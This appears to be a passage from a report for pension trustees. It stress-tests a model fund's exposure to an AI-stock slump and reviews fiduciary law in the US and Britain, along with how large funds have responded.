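Most pension boards set a target for each asset class and let a separate team fill it. An infrastructure team with 8% of the fund to invest compares a data centre with toll roads and airports, and has no reason to ask how much the equity team has already invested in AI. The total portfolio approach removes these divisions, so every investment competes with all the others for a place in the fund. CalPERS recently adopted it, as 赵 reports. Its board chose a reference portfolio of 75% shares and 25% bonds, and limited how far the staff's investments may depart from it.

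The approach makes staff ask what the fund will sell to pay for a new investment. Suppose the model fund wants to put $100 million into a data-centre fund. If it sells global shares, it gains $100 million of AI exposure and gives up $37 million, so its exposure rises by $63 million. If it sells bonds, it gives up only $3 million, so its exposure rises by $97 million. An infrastructure team working to its own target would report the same $100 million purchase in both cases.

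Good data matter more than the name of the approach. Aware Super finished rebuilding its investment platform in June 2026, and Michael Clavin, its head of liquidity and markets, told Bloomberg that the system suits tracking AI across the whole fund. A reference portfolio can also hide AI exposure. If the 75% of CalPERS's reference portfolio that is in shares follows the global index and its bonds resemble the Aggregate, that portfolio has 28.5% in AI, more than the model fund. A fund measured against it could hold a quarter of its assets in AI and appear cautious.

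### What a fall would cost

The central test assumes that AI-linked shares fall by 50%, the reasonable central case from earlier overbuilds, and that other shares fall by 15%. Assets other than shares keep their value if they aren't exposed to AI.

| Holding | Value before | Fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked shares | $1,665 million | 50% | $832.5 million |
| Other shares | $2,835 million | 15% | $425.3 million |
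| AI-linked bonds | $75 million | 10% | $7.5 million |
| AI-linked private equity | $175 million | 50% | $87.5 million |
| AI-linked property and infrastructure | $230 million | 30% | $69.0 million |
| AI-linked private credit | $55 million | 20% | $11.0 million |
| Total | | | $1,432.8 million |

The model fund loses $1.43 billion, or 14.3% of its assets. Its funded ratio falls from 84.7% to 72.6%, since it now has $8.57 billion to meet $11.8 billion of promises. If the sponsor makes up the loss in equal payments over 20 years, and the fund earns 7% a year:

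yearly cost = loss × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) = $1,433 million × 0.0944 = about $135 million

A sponsor with a payroll of $2 billion would have to contribute almost 7 cents for every dollar of pay, on top of the roughly 32 cents the average public employer already contributes. These extra payments would total $2.7 billion over the 20 years, but would shrink if AI shares recovered.

Nearly a third of the loss comes from shares that have nothing to do with AI, so the assumption that they fall by 15% needs checking. Van der Jagt notes that when American tariffs hit markets in the spring of 2025, the Magnificent Seven lost 14% and the rest of the S&P 500 lost 11%. If other shares fell in the same proportion to AI shares in this test, they would lose 39%. That exaggerates how far an AI slump would spread, because tariffs hurt most companies directly. The table shows how the result changes with different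 assumptions.

| Case | Loss | Funded ratio | Extra cost a year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central test | 14.3% | 72.6% | $135 million |
| Central test, and other bonds fall 6% | 15.8% | 71.4% | $149 million |
| Other shares fall 30% | 18.6% | 69.0% | $175 million |
| AI shares fall 80%, other shares 30% | 23.6% | 64.8% | $223 million |

For every extra 10 percentage points that other shares fall, the fund loses $284 million, more than the $175 million it loses on all its AI-linked bonds and private assets together in the central test. A board with limited time should therefore work out how far an AI slump might spread before refining its estimate of private credit.

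The central test is lenient in two other ways. It assumes no loss on the $825 million of private equity outside AI, which would probably fall along with listed shares. A 15% fall there would cost another $124 million. The test also ignores debt on buildings, which would multiply the owners' losses, as in the earlier example of a lease renewal.

### Tests that others have published

Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the sovereign fund, publishes stress tests every year. Its *Stress testing* uses the fund's holdings at the end of 2025. The analysts start with a scenario in which something goes wrong and estimate how it would change the main drivers of prices: dividend growth, the extra return investors demand for owning shares, expected inflation, real interest rates and the extra yield on long bonds. They then use these estimates to calculate new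 prices for each type of asset.

In the "AI correction" scenario, AI spending fails to raise productivity, investors expect less growth, and the damage spreads as households feel poorer and finance becomes harder to get. Central banks cut interest rates, so bonds gain value. The other scenarios concern trade barriers, government debt and failed harvests.

| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Real assets | Whole fund |
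|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −16% | −35% |
| Fragmented world | −49% | −5% | −27% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −34% | −32% |
| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −21% | −20% |

The AI correction would cost Norway 7.4 trillion kroner. This scenario is more severe than the one in the previous year's report because AI spending and market concentration have grown since. It is also far harsher than the model fund's central test, in which the whole share portfolio falls by 28%. Global shares could fall by 53% if AI companies lost 80% of their value and all other companies lost 37%.

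If shares and real assets fell and bonds rose as much as in the Norwegian case, the model fund would lose about $2.4 billion, even if its private equity and private credit held their value. If private equity fell as far as listed shares, the loss would be $2.9 billion, or 29%, and the funded ratio would drop to 60%. The fund would lose a smaller percentage than Norway's because it has a smaller proportion of its money in shares.

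Norges Bank Investment Management considers the scenarios unlikely, so a trustee shouldn't read 35% as a forecast. But it also points out that several could happen at once, and that a breakdown in world trade could itself undermine the returns on AI investment.

The Dutch central bank made a similar point in November 2026, when its president, Olaf Sleijpen, said the main danger was a combination of shocks, such as cyberattacks, a stock market correction and higher interest rates. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system* that the bank put Dutch exposure to investment in AI infrastructure at about €13.5 billion. This exposure is small, but borrowing and complicated financing could spread losses in ways that are hard to predict.

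The headline of Cedar News' *DNB slaat alarm* (2026) gave a much larger figure, €120 billion of Dutch pension money at stake. This could be a loss or the value of the holdings at risk, and a trustee should find out which before using it. Dutch pension funds held a little over €150 billion in technology shares in July 2025, so a loss of €120 billion would require those shares to fall by about 80%, or the funds' entire listed share portfolio to fall by about a third. That loss would be about 6% of the funds' total assets, less than half the model fund's percentage loss, because Dutch funds keep much less of their money in listed shares.

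Some tests are too narrow to be much use because they ignore how a fall in AI shares spreads to other prices. In *Dutch pension funds face tech reckoning, warns central bank*, PME's strategist halved the share prices of the Magnificent Seven and left every other price unchanged. Halving only the prices of the model fund's AI shares gives a loss of 8.3%, compared with 14.3% when the fall spreads.

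*What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, estimates that a crash like that of the early 2000s would erase about $33 trillion of share value, more than a year of American GDP. It describes one version in which share prices collapse and another in which AI borrowers also default, and it advises financial institutions to test falls of 30%, 40% and 50% in share prices generally. Those falls would cost the model fund 13.5%, 18% and 22.5% of its assets through shares alone. Oliver Wyman also considers a milder outcome possible, because share valuations haven't reached the extremes of 2000 and rich companies back some of the debt. Its most useful comparison is with 2008, when banks discovered that they were far more exposed to American housing than their own reports had shown.

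### October and November 2026

The autumn of 2026 provided a partial check on these assumptions. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. The Nasdaq Composite fell less and was about 12% below its October record on 4 December. If all the model fund's AI shares had fallen by a quarter, it would have lost $416 million, and its funded ratio would have dropped to 81.2%. A 12% fall would have meant a loss of $200 million. The fund's loss would probably have been between the two, so the central test is several times harsher than that autumn's fall. Chip shares would have had to fall another third from their end-of-November level to match it.

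The gap between the chip index and the Nasdaq also shows that a single percentage for all AI shares hides how much their losses can differ. Meketa argues that a bubble with winners and losers calls for a different response from one in which everyone loses. For an index fund the average fall is enough, because the fund loses the same amount whether every AI share halves or half of them by value fall by 80% and the rest by 20%. The difference matters a great deal to a fund that has put most of its AI money into the shares that fall by 80%.

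Bonds gave less protection than the Norwegian scenario assumes. According to Gore-Langton, the Dutch central bank said that interest rates had risen sharply worldwide in recent months, to their highest since 2000, which lowers bond prices. Inflation and government debt may have caused the rise, rather than AI, but a pension fund holding shares and bonds would have lost money on both.

A board that reruns the test in December should start from December prices. If AI shares have already fallen by 25%, taking another 50% off their April value would count part of the loss twice.

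### A saver two years from retirement

Suppose an American has $400,000 in a target date fund and plans to retire in two years. If the fund holds half its money in global shares and half in bonds that resemble the Aggregate, the saver's AI exposure is $74,000 in shares and $6,000 in bonds, or 20% of the account.

| Case | Loss | Account afterwards | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | none | $400,000 | $16,000 |
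| Central test | $56,500 (14.1%) | $343,500 | $13,740 |
| Other shares fall 30% | $75,400 (18.9%) | $324,600 | $12,984 |
| Norwegian AI correction | $86,000 (21.5%) | $314,000 | $12,560 |

The last column uses the common rule of thumb that a retiree spends 4% of the account in the first year. In the central test, the saver loses about $190 a month of retirement income. The percentage loss is almost the same as the model fund's, but the fund's sponsor has 20 years to make it up and the saver has two. A saver who contributes $12,000 a year would need almost five years of contributions to replace the money. Without contributions, the account would have to grow by 16% to return to its old size.

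A saver who has moved everything into a fund of large American companies faces a much bigger loss. If AI companies make up 48% of that fund, which is Benham and MacLellan's figure for the American market, the saver loses $127,200, or 32% of the account, in the central test.

### Old correlations and old prices

A common mistake in these tests is to assume that assets will move together only as much as they did in the past. Suppose AI holdings are 22% of a portfolio and their returns typically vary by 30% a year, while the other 78% varies by 10%. The risk of the whole depends on the correlation between the two parts, written ρ:

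portfolio variation = √((0.22 × 30)² + (0.78 × 10)² + 2 × ρ × (0.22 × 30) × (0.78 × 10))

The portfolio varies by 11.2% a year with a correlation of 0.2 and by 13.7% with a correlation of 0.8, so the same holdings are more than a fifth riskier at the higher correlation. Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth business, thinks AI is already making shares and corporate credit move together more closely, according to 赵.

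Replaying past crises has the same weakness. When Norges Bank Investment Management applied price changes from two stretches of the dot-com crash to its current portfolio, the fund lost 8.9% and 12.5%, and bonds rose both times. The two stretches cover only 16 months of a fall that lasted two and a half years. When it replayed the interest rate rises of 2022, shares fell by 21.5% and bonds by 14.4%. A board that tests only against the dot-com crash is assuming that bonds will rise when shares fall. It should run its AI test once with bonds rising and once with them falling.

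Old valuations of private assets cause a different error. Listed shares and bonds would show their losses at once, but managers might take two or three quarters to mark down data centres and start-ups. In the central test, the model fund would at first report a loss of $1.27 billion and a funded ratio of 74.0%. The other $167.5 million of losses would appear later, perhaps after the board had set the next year's contributions. A trustee can avoid this error by applying the assumed falls to private and listed holdings on the same day.

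### Whether the fund can pay its bills

A fund has to find cash while prices are low, but many tests measure only the value of the portfolio. Private assets make up $3 billion, or 30%, of the model fund before the fall. After shares and bonds drop, the fund is worth $8.73 billion and private assets make up 34% of it, before any manager has marked them down.

The larger share is a problem because the fund can't easily sell these assets. To return to its original mix, the model fund would have to buy $688 million of shares while prices were low. It could raise $309 million by selling bonds, but the other $380 million would have to come from private assets. Selling those to another investor at a 20% discount would cost $76 million.

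Meanwhile, capital calls continue. Suppose that over the next year managers call $300 million, pension payments exceed contributions by $250 million, and the private funds return only $50 million because they can't sell their holdings at good prices. The model fund must then find $500 million. That is more than its surplus of bonds, so it has to sell shares or let its bonds fall below their target instead of buying shares while they are cheap. By the end of the year, private assets reach about 37% of the fund, even after managers have marked down the AI holdings. Some of the new money may also go into AI. Tarbox told Bloomberg that almost every fund New York City commits to inevitably brings more AI exposure.

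LACERA's papers show that a fund's cash can be small compared with its commitments. In May 2026 the fund held $1.23 billion in cash and similar assets, 1.3% of its total. The next month its chief investment officer reported about $800 million in new commitments to three private funds. Managers will call that money over several years, and LACERA also has billions in shares and bonds that it can sell, so this is no sign of trouble. But such a fund needs to know what it would sell in a bad year, and LACERA's current review of its asset mix includes stress testing and an analysis of how quickly it can raise cash.

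Derivatives can require cash even sooner than private funds. Many pension plans use interest rate swaps, contracts that gain value when rates fall, to match their liabilities. If rates rise, the plan gets a margin call and must hand over cash or safe bonds as security, often within a day. On $1 billion of swaps with a duration of 12, a one-percentage-point rise in rates would require about $120 million. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists margin calls among the risks pension funds need to prepare for, and advises fund managers to test hypothetical shocks as well as past ones.

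The sponsor may also need money when markets fall. Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* reports a warning from Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, that tax revenue could fall and welfare costs rise just as the fund was able to transfer less to the state. He thinks the worst decisions are made in falling markets, often in a panic. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* describes using the scenarios as a basis for internal exercises. The model fund's board could take a similar precaution in an afternoon by supposing that the central test had happened and deciding which assets it would sell, and in what order, to raise the $500 million.

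## What the law asks of trustees

If an AI slump cost the model fund $1.43 billion, its trustees would not automatically have broken the law. Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to manage money carefully and solely for the people it is meant to benefit. Courts enforce it mainly by examining how trustees reached a decision with the information they had at the time. If two boards held the same portfolio and lost the same 14.3%, a board whose minutes record what it measured and why it kept its holdings would probably win in court, while one that never discussed its AI exposure might not.

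Judging trustees by their process suits investment, where results don't reliably show whether a decision was careful. But a board can commission a long report and then ignore it, so courts also look at whether the decision followed from the analysis.

### Private plans under ERISA

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the pensions and 401(k) plans of private employers in the United States. There are roughly 837,000 of these plans, holding more than $12 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026). ERISA applies to fiduciaries, the people with discretion over how a plan is run. At many companies, they include a committee of executives who do not call themselves trustees.

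Fiduciaries must act only to provide benefits and pay reasonable expenses. They must also be as careful and skilful as a prudent person familiar with such matters would be in the same situation, so good intentions do not excuse a lack of care or skill.

A separate clause requires trustees to diversify "so as to minimize the risk of large losses", unless it is clearly prudent not to. The Act sets no percentage. The congressional report that accompanied it in 1974 says fiduciaries should consider how a plan's money is spread across industries and regions, and warns against putting too much into different kinds of securities that all depend on one enterprise. The model fund's shares, bonds, buildings and loans that depend on Alphabet come to 2.4% of its assets, which hardly seems too much. A fund with 15% of its assets dependent on one company would have a problem however many asset classes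 it used. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied the exception to a plan that had put nearly two-thirds of its assets into a single piece of land, because the purchase was clearly prudent in the circumstances.

A 1979 Labor Department regulation directs fiduciaries to consider an investment's role in the whole portfolio, including whether the plan will have enough cash to meet its needs. A board that commits money to data-centre funds without checking how it would meet capital calls in a bad year has skipped a step listed in the regulation.

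Fiduciaries who breach these duties must personally repay the plan's resulting losses, though employers usually buy insurance to cover them. A court can also remove the fiduciaries.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), workers complained that their 401(k) offered retail versions of funds that were available in cheaper institutional versions. The employer had added some of them more than six years before the lawsuit, which is normally too long ago to sue over. The Court held that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, separate from the duty to choose them well. This matters for index funds because their contents change. An S&P 500 fund that a committee chose in 2015 is much more concentrated today.

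*Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) concerned a menu of more than 400 options, some of them allegedly overpriced. A lower court had dismissed the case partly because the menu also included the cheap funds that the workers said they wanted. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, so trustees can't defend a poor AI fund by pointing to a good bond fund on the same menu. The Court also told judges to give due regard to the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make.

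*Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) gives trustees more protection. A bank's retirement plan kept its money in the bank's own shares, which fell 74% between 2007 and 2009. Workers argued that the plan should have sold because of public warnings about subprime lending. The Court found it generally implausible, absent special circumstances, that fiduciaries could tell from public information alone that the market had mispriced a listed share. A trustee sued for failing to predict an AI slump from newspaper articles therefore has a strong defense.

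But ERISA exempts plans of that kind from the duty to diversify when they hold the employer's shares, so the Court never considered whether holding so much of one share was itself a breach. The Court also relied on there being a market price. Appraised data centres and unlisted AI start-ups don't have one, so a trustee who accepts a manager's valuation of them without question can't claim to be deferring to the market.

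### The Intel case

The fourth case, *Anderson v. Intel*, is about what savers must show to get a lawsuit past its first stage. Intel put part of its workers' retirement money into hedge funds and private equity to reduce the risk of losses like those of 2008. Stock prices then rose for years, and Intel's funds lagged. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case* reports that private equity, hedge funds and commodities made up as much as 36.71% of one Intel fund at the end of 2013.

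The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected the case in May 2025 because the workers had compared Intel's funds with share-heavy retail funds that had different aims. It held that savers who rely on poor performance need a meaningful benchmark, an investment with similar aims and risks. In the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, a better-performing fund can help to show imprudence but isn't required, because prudence is about how trustees make decisions. For now, a court in Ohio might allow a complaint that would be dismissed in California.

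The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the case. The Labor Department backed Intel, arguing that doing worse than investments outside the plan does not by itself suggest imprudence. The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers, also filed a brief and warns of "Monday-morning quarterbacking" if courts allow mismatched comparisons. AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, probably supports the workers, although PLANSPONSOR lists it among Intel's supporters. The Supreme Court's docket for *Winston R. Anderson, et al., Petitioners v. Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee* (2025) shows that AARP filed four days after the workers did and more than two months before Intel's brief was due.

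Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* reports that at the hearing on 6 October several justices favoured requiring a meaningful comparison. The Court had not ruled by early December. A ruling for Intel would make performance claims hardest for the most unusual investments. If a default fund put 10% of savers' money into data centres and did badly, few funds would resemble it closely enough to serve as a benchmark. The savers would then have to find evidence of a flawed process, and most of that evidence is in the committee's files.

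Lower courts already emphasise process. In Law360's *3rd Circ. ERISA Ruling Stresses Process Over Perfect Returns*, lawyers at Nixon Peabody read a recent ruling for Quest Diagnostics as a sign that employers who can show how they made their decisions should remain protected.

### Public plans and who can sue

ERISA does not cover state and local government plans, so state law governs the model fund's trustees. Most states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 for private trusts, and many apply similar rules to public pensions. Under that Act, courts judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and judge trustees by what they knew when they acted. Other states copy ERISA's wording, and some also limit how much a fund can hold in particular asset classes.

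California's constitution, which binds CalPERS and LACERA, requires boards to diversify so as to minimise the risk of loss and maximise the rate of return, unless diversifying is clearly imprudent. It also ranks the duty to members above any other duty, which a board can cite when politicians want it to invest in a local project they favour. Under such a rule, LACERA's AI estimate is useful evidence that the board asked about its exposure. The board would be in a stronger position if its papers also explained why the exposure was acceptable.

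The right to sue depends on who bears the loss. A 401(k) saver can sue over a breach that reduces the saver's own account, but members of defined benefit plans usually can't sue. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retirees claimed that mismanagement had cost their plan about $750 million. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, because their pensions would be the same whether they won or lost. The Labor Department and the plan's other fiduciaries can still sue.

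A few weeks later, Kentucky's highest court followed *Thole* in a case brought by members of the state's underfunded pension system over its hedge fund investments. The attorney general then took up the claims. Rules differ in other states, and some allow taxpayers to sue, but the taxpayers who would cover the model fund's $135 million a year often have no better remedy than voting.

### British trustees

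In Britain, the Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005 require most workplace schemes with trustees to avoid "excessive reliance" on any one asset, issuer or group of companies. A group here means companies under common control, so Microsoft and Nvidia don't form one, even if their fortunes are linked. But the same regulation also requires trustees to avoid accumulations of risk in the portfolio as a whole. Shares, bonds and buildings that all depend on AI spending fit that description better. Trustees must also keep unlisted assets to a prudent level. Schemes with fewer than 100 members face lighter rules.

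The Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace schemes, published guidance on this risk on 22 October 2026. Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) reports that the regulator warned schemes may have hidden exposure as AI's influence on markets grows. The regulator wants trustees to look across the whole portfolio, because even diversified holdings may share AI risks. The left column below lists the regulator's five expectations, as reported in Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*. The right column shows what a scheme with the model fund's holdings could record, using the tests already run.

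| Expectation | What trustees could record |
|---|---|
| Assess total exposure, direct and indirect, across asset classes | About 22% of assets, with the scope and date |
| Use scenario analysis to test the portfolio under severe but plausible stress | A 14.3% loss in the central test |
| Review whether diversification would still work if correlations changed | A 15.8% loss if other bonds also fall 6% |
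| Challenge advisers and managers on how markets could affect the scheme | Each manager's answers, including who ultimately pays on its largest AI holdings |
| Take proportionate action | A decision with reasons and a review date, even if the decision is to change nothing |

Guidance is not law, and a scheme can depart from it. But trustees who ignore it will struggle to argue later that nobody could have expected them to look. Ben Gunnee, the regulator's executive director of market oversight, wants them to do this work now. The word "proportionate" lets small schemes reasonably rely on their fund manager's figures and a discussion at one meeting.

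Members can complain to the Pensions Ombudsman or go to court, but proving a breach is not enough to win compensation. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), the bank had misunderstood its investment powers and failed to review a family trust's holdings regularly. The beneficiary who sued still lost because she couldn't show that proper management would have left her better off.

### Whether a standard index is enough

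A trustee who holds a standard global index can argue that ERISA measures conduct against what other prudent people do, and most of them hold something very similar. Under *Dudenhoeffer*, courts don't expect trustees to value Nvidia better than the market does. Low cost also counts in the trustee's favour, and trust law has long accepted index funds as a sensible way to own shares. In the US, a fund that describes itself as diversified normally faces a limit on how much of its money can be in positions above 5%, but since 2019 the securities regulator's staff have let index funds exceed that limit when the index itself becomes more concentrated.

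The opposing argument starts from the duty to diversify, which is meant to limit large losses. An index that would lose heavily if one theme failed does not obviously serve that purpose, whatever other funds are doing. If everyone holds the same concentrated portfolio, comparing trustees with their peers can't reveal a shared mistake. Under *Tibble*, trustees must also review their old decisions afresh.

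American courts have not settled how to apply the duty to concentrated 401(k) funds. In 2020 two appeals courts considered plans that had kept the shares of a single company after a corporate split. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the claim because the menu gave savers enough other choices to diversify for themselves. The Fourth Circuit allowed a similar claim to proceed because it thought fiduciaries must consider each fund on the menu. Neither case concerned an index of hundreds of companies, and no American court appears to have found a broad index fund imprudent because a few companies dominated it.

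The better view is that the index is a defensible way to choose which shares to own, but it doesn't determine how many shares a fund with an 84.7% funded ratio should own, or how much more AI exposure its property and private equity teams should add. Trustees make those decisions, and the fund's total exposure depends on them. A board that keeps the index and can show why its overall mix suits its members and sponsor has met the duty on most readings of the law. Arguing only that the fund followed its benchmark would probably be enough today in many courts, but it is a weak defence for a defined benefit board, and weaker still in Britain since October.

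### Three trustees

Suppose that three trustees each started with the model fund's holdings, and that the general rules above apply to all of them.

The first trustee never measured the fund's AI exposure. If AI shares fall by half, this trustee has no record to produce and has probably breached the duty to monitor. Liability is less certain, because the breach must have caused a loss. A court might conclude that a careful trustee would have measured the exposure and kept the index anyway, so the breach caused no loss. If it decided that a careful trustee would have moved half the AI shares into bonds that held their value, the damages would be about $416 million of the $1.43 billion lost. Once a breach is established, American appeals courts disagree about who has to prove whether it caused the loss. If AI shares keep rising, nobody is likely to sue, though a regulator could still object.

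A second trustee measured its exposure at 22%, ran the test, asked whether the sponsor could afford the extra $135 million a year, and kept the index. This is the safest position if the board's records support the decision. But if the sponsor had said it couldn't pay and the board had simply moved to the next agenda item, those records would be the best evidence against the board.

The third trustee halved the fund's AI shares and bought bonds. AI shares then rose 30% while the bonds earned 4%, so the fund missed a gain of about $216 million, or 2.2% of its assets. Intel's fiduciaries made a similar trade and have won in two courts so far. A trustee who sold because AI shares were overpriced is claiming to see what the market missed, and the Supreme Court was skeptical of such claims in *Dudenhoeffer*, but one who sold because the sponsor couldn't absorb a 14% loss doesn't need a forecast.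 The board should write that aim down before selling and adopt a benchmark that matches it, as Intel did.

### Private assets in 401(k) plans

Governments are also pushing savers' money towards private assets, which can include data centres and loans to build them. In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14330, which aims to open 401(k) plans to these assets. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EBSA proposed rule on fiduciary duties in selecting designated investment alternatives* (2026) notes that the order directs the Labor Department to prioritise reducing ERISA litigation. In August 2025 the department also rescinded a 2021 statement urging caution on private equity, and in March 2026 it proposed a new rule.

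The Department of Labor announced the final rule on 8 December, as Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments*. Under the rule's optional safe harbour, the department will treat fiduciaries choosing a fund for a 401(k) menu as having met the duty of prudence if they weigh six factors, reach a reasonable judgment and act on it. The factors are performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, the performance benchmark and complexity. The safe harbour also covers default funds and takes effect 65 days after official publication.

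After receiving more than 47,000 comments, the department dropped a line from the draft rule that presumed compliant fiduciaries to be prudent, though the final rule still entitles their judgment to deference. The department also restored the 1979 requirement that fiduciaries act in line with their analysis, which partly answers the complaint that committees could treat the process as a formality. How much protection the rule gives depends on judges, who since a 2024 Supreme Court decision must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

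Supporters see the rule as giving savers a choice that pension funds already have. *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?* (Antonelli, 2026), from Georgetown University's retirement research centre, argues for the safe harbour. The Investment Company Institute cites its own research, which found that 40 years in a target date fund with 20% in private assets produced a materially higher median balance. The Institute's members sell funds, and the result depends on the returns it assumed for private assets, which lagged listed shares badly from 2023 to 2025. Opponents say that savers will end up in assets that are harder to value, and that lawsuits have pushed fees down. Bloomberg reported that almost 12,000 comments supporting the rule may have been fabricated.

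None of the six factors directly covers overlap with what savers already own. A committee could work through all six for a data-centre fund without asking how much AI exposure its default fund already has. Based on the AI proportions used in the model fund's total, moving 10% of a saver's account from global shares to a mixed infrastructure fund would lower the saver's AI exposure by 1.7 percentage points. Moving the same amount from bonds would raise it by 1.7 points, or by 9.7 points if the money went into a fund that owned only data centres. ERISA's duty to diversify still applies, so a careful committee should add overlap to the list.

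### Pressure to invest at home

British ministers have relied on targets. In May 2025, 17 large pension providers signed the Mansion House Accord, a voluntary pledge to put at least 10% of their default funds into private assets by 2030, with at least half of that in Britain, subject to their duties to savers. The government's 2025 pensions bill included a reserve power to make such investment compulsory, with an exemption for schemes that could show it would harm their members. LCP's *Pensions Bulletin 2026/21* (2026) records that the Pension Schemes Act 2026 became law in April. Trustees should check the Act as passed, and any regulations under it, before treating a target as binding.

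Where no binding rule applies, trustees must put members first. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the mineworkers' union wanted the miners' pension scheme to stop buying more foreign assets and to avoid industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled against them because members' interests normally mean their financial interests, and many members were pensioners or widows who would gain little from a stronger coal industry. Trustees can buy British assets that offer a good return for the risk, but the country's need for investment is not a sufficient reason.

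The two policies conflict over AI infrastructure. A stake in a data centre in Slough, like the one GLIL bought, counts towards a target for British private assets but also adds to the concentration that the Pensions Regulator has warned about. A board should record both effects.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign funds usually have no members who can sue. They answer to the governments that own them, under the laws that created them. Norway's finance ministry sets its fund's benchmark and limits and reports each year to parliament, which debates those choices. The fund publishes its stress tests, so Norwegians can read that an AI correction might cut its value by 35% and vote with that in mind. Abu Dhabi's MGX has no comparable check. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president.

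The main international standard for sovereign wealth funds is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary principles that a group of the funds agreed in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. Western governments had begun to worry that state investors would buy companies for political reasons. The principles cover legal structure, governance and risk management, and under them funds should aim for the best financial return for the risk they take. A fund may pursue other goals if it states them in its investment policy and discloses them publicly. So a fund that accepts lower returns to help build a domestic AI industry can still comply if it discloses that aim. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, whose members endorse the principles, publishes members' self-assessments but can't fine a fund or overturn an investment.

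## Choosing how to respond

The model fund's trustees can leave the portfolio alone, change which shares it holds, pay for protection or stop adding AI exposure through private funds. Most of these choices cost money in every year without a market fall, so a board should estimate the cost of each before choosing.

### Keeping the exposure

A fund might keep the exposure because the market may be right about AI. Meketa calculates that every $100 of earnings per share in 2019 has since grown to $847 for the Magnificent Seven, compared with $138 for the rest of the S&P 500. A fund that sold the Magnificent Seven early because they had become too large would have missed much of that growth. CalPERS, which holds mainly cap-weighted shares, earned 24.1% on its shares and 14.8% on the whole fund in the year to June 2026.

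Denmark's ATP, which manages over $100 billion, has announced no large cut. Its chief investment officer, Mikkel Svenstrup, thinks share prices reflect expectations of very strong profit growth and are unusually sensitive to disappointment, according to 金融界's *全球超级养老金集体减配美股，AI集中度敲响警钟！* (2026). The Ohio School Employees Retirement System, with more than $20 billion, planned in October to review its full portfolio to find out how much AI exposure it has, according to 新浪网's *担忧集中度风险，大型养老金计划减持AI投资* (2026).

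Some funds have sold a small part of their technology holdings. New York State's main pension fund sold 5% of its Nvidia shares, 5.2% of Alphabet, 4.4% of Microsoft and 3.7% of Apple before prices began to slide in July, though Chief Investment Officer's *New York State Pension Returns 6.1% in Q1* describes the cuts as sharp. If the model fund sold 5% of its AI shares and bought other shares, it would lose $29 million less in the central test, or 0.3% of its assets.

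### Holding fewer American shares

| Fund | Size | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Retirement Trust | about US$260 billion | Below the MSCI World index's US weight this year | Valuations somewhat high, though no dot-com-style collapse expected |
| La Caisse, Canada | US$388 billion | More shares outside big technology | AI risk is the most important factor in how it allocates shares |
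| People's Pension, UK | about £45 billion | 49% of shares in the US, against 64% in the global index | Indexes diversify less than they used to |

People's Pension had 53% of its shares in the US at the end of 2025, according to an October 2026 *Financial Times* report cited by 金融界. Also according to the report, Vincent Delisle of La Caisse still thinks diversification and patience are necessary, although more diversified investors have recently trailed the index.

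Selling American shares is an inefficient way to reduce AI exposure. By Benham and MacLellan's figures, AI companies make up 48% of American shares and 37% of global ones, which implies about 17% of shares in the rest of the world. If the model fund cut its American shares from 64% to 49% of its share portfolio, as People's Pension has, its AI share would fall only from 37% to about 32%. Reaching 27% this way would mean cutting American shares to 31%. Buying emerging-market shares with the money would reduce AI exposure even less, since three Asian chipmakers recently made up about 30% of the emerging-market index.

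Many funds are moving in this direction. Marsh surveyed 430 institutions, and about a third planned to reduce US shares over the next year, twice as many as a year earlier. Create-Research and the fund manager Amundi surveyed 167 pension funds and found that about three-quarters had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the US, according to 凤凰网's *全球养老金巨头，加速撤离美国资产* (2026). "Up to 10%" could include very small moves, and the funds were also worried about American politics, government debt and the dollar.

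### What it cost CPP Investments

CPP Investments has published an unusually full record of what holding less AI can cost. Its chief executive, John Graham, said the fund was "knowingly underweight" AI companies in its American shares and called the experience "super painful" (JBizNews, *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising*, 2026). In the year to March 2026, the fund earned 7.8% and its benchmark 13.2% (Pension Pulse, *A Discussion With CPP Investments' CEO on Their Fiscal Year 2026 Results*, 2026). On the C$714 billion the fund held at the start of the year, the gap was worth about C$39 billion.

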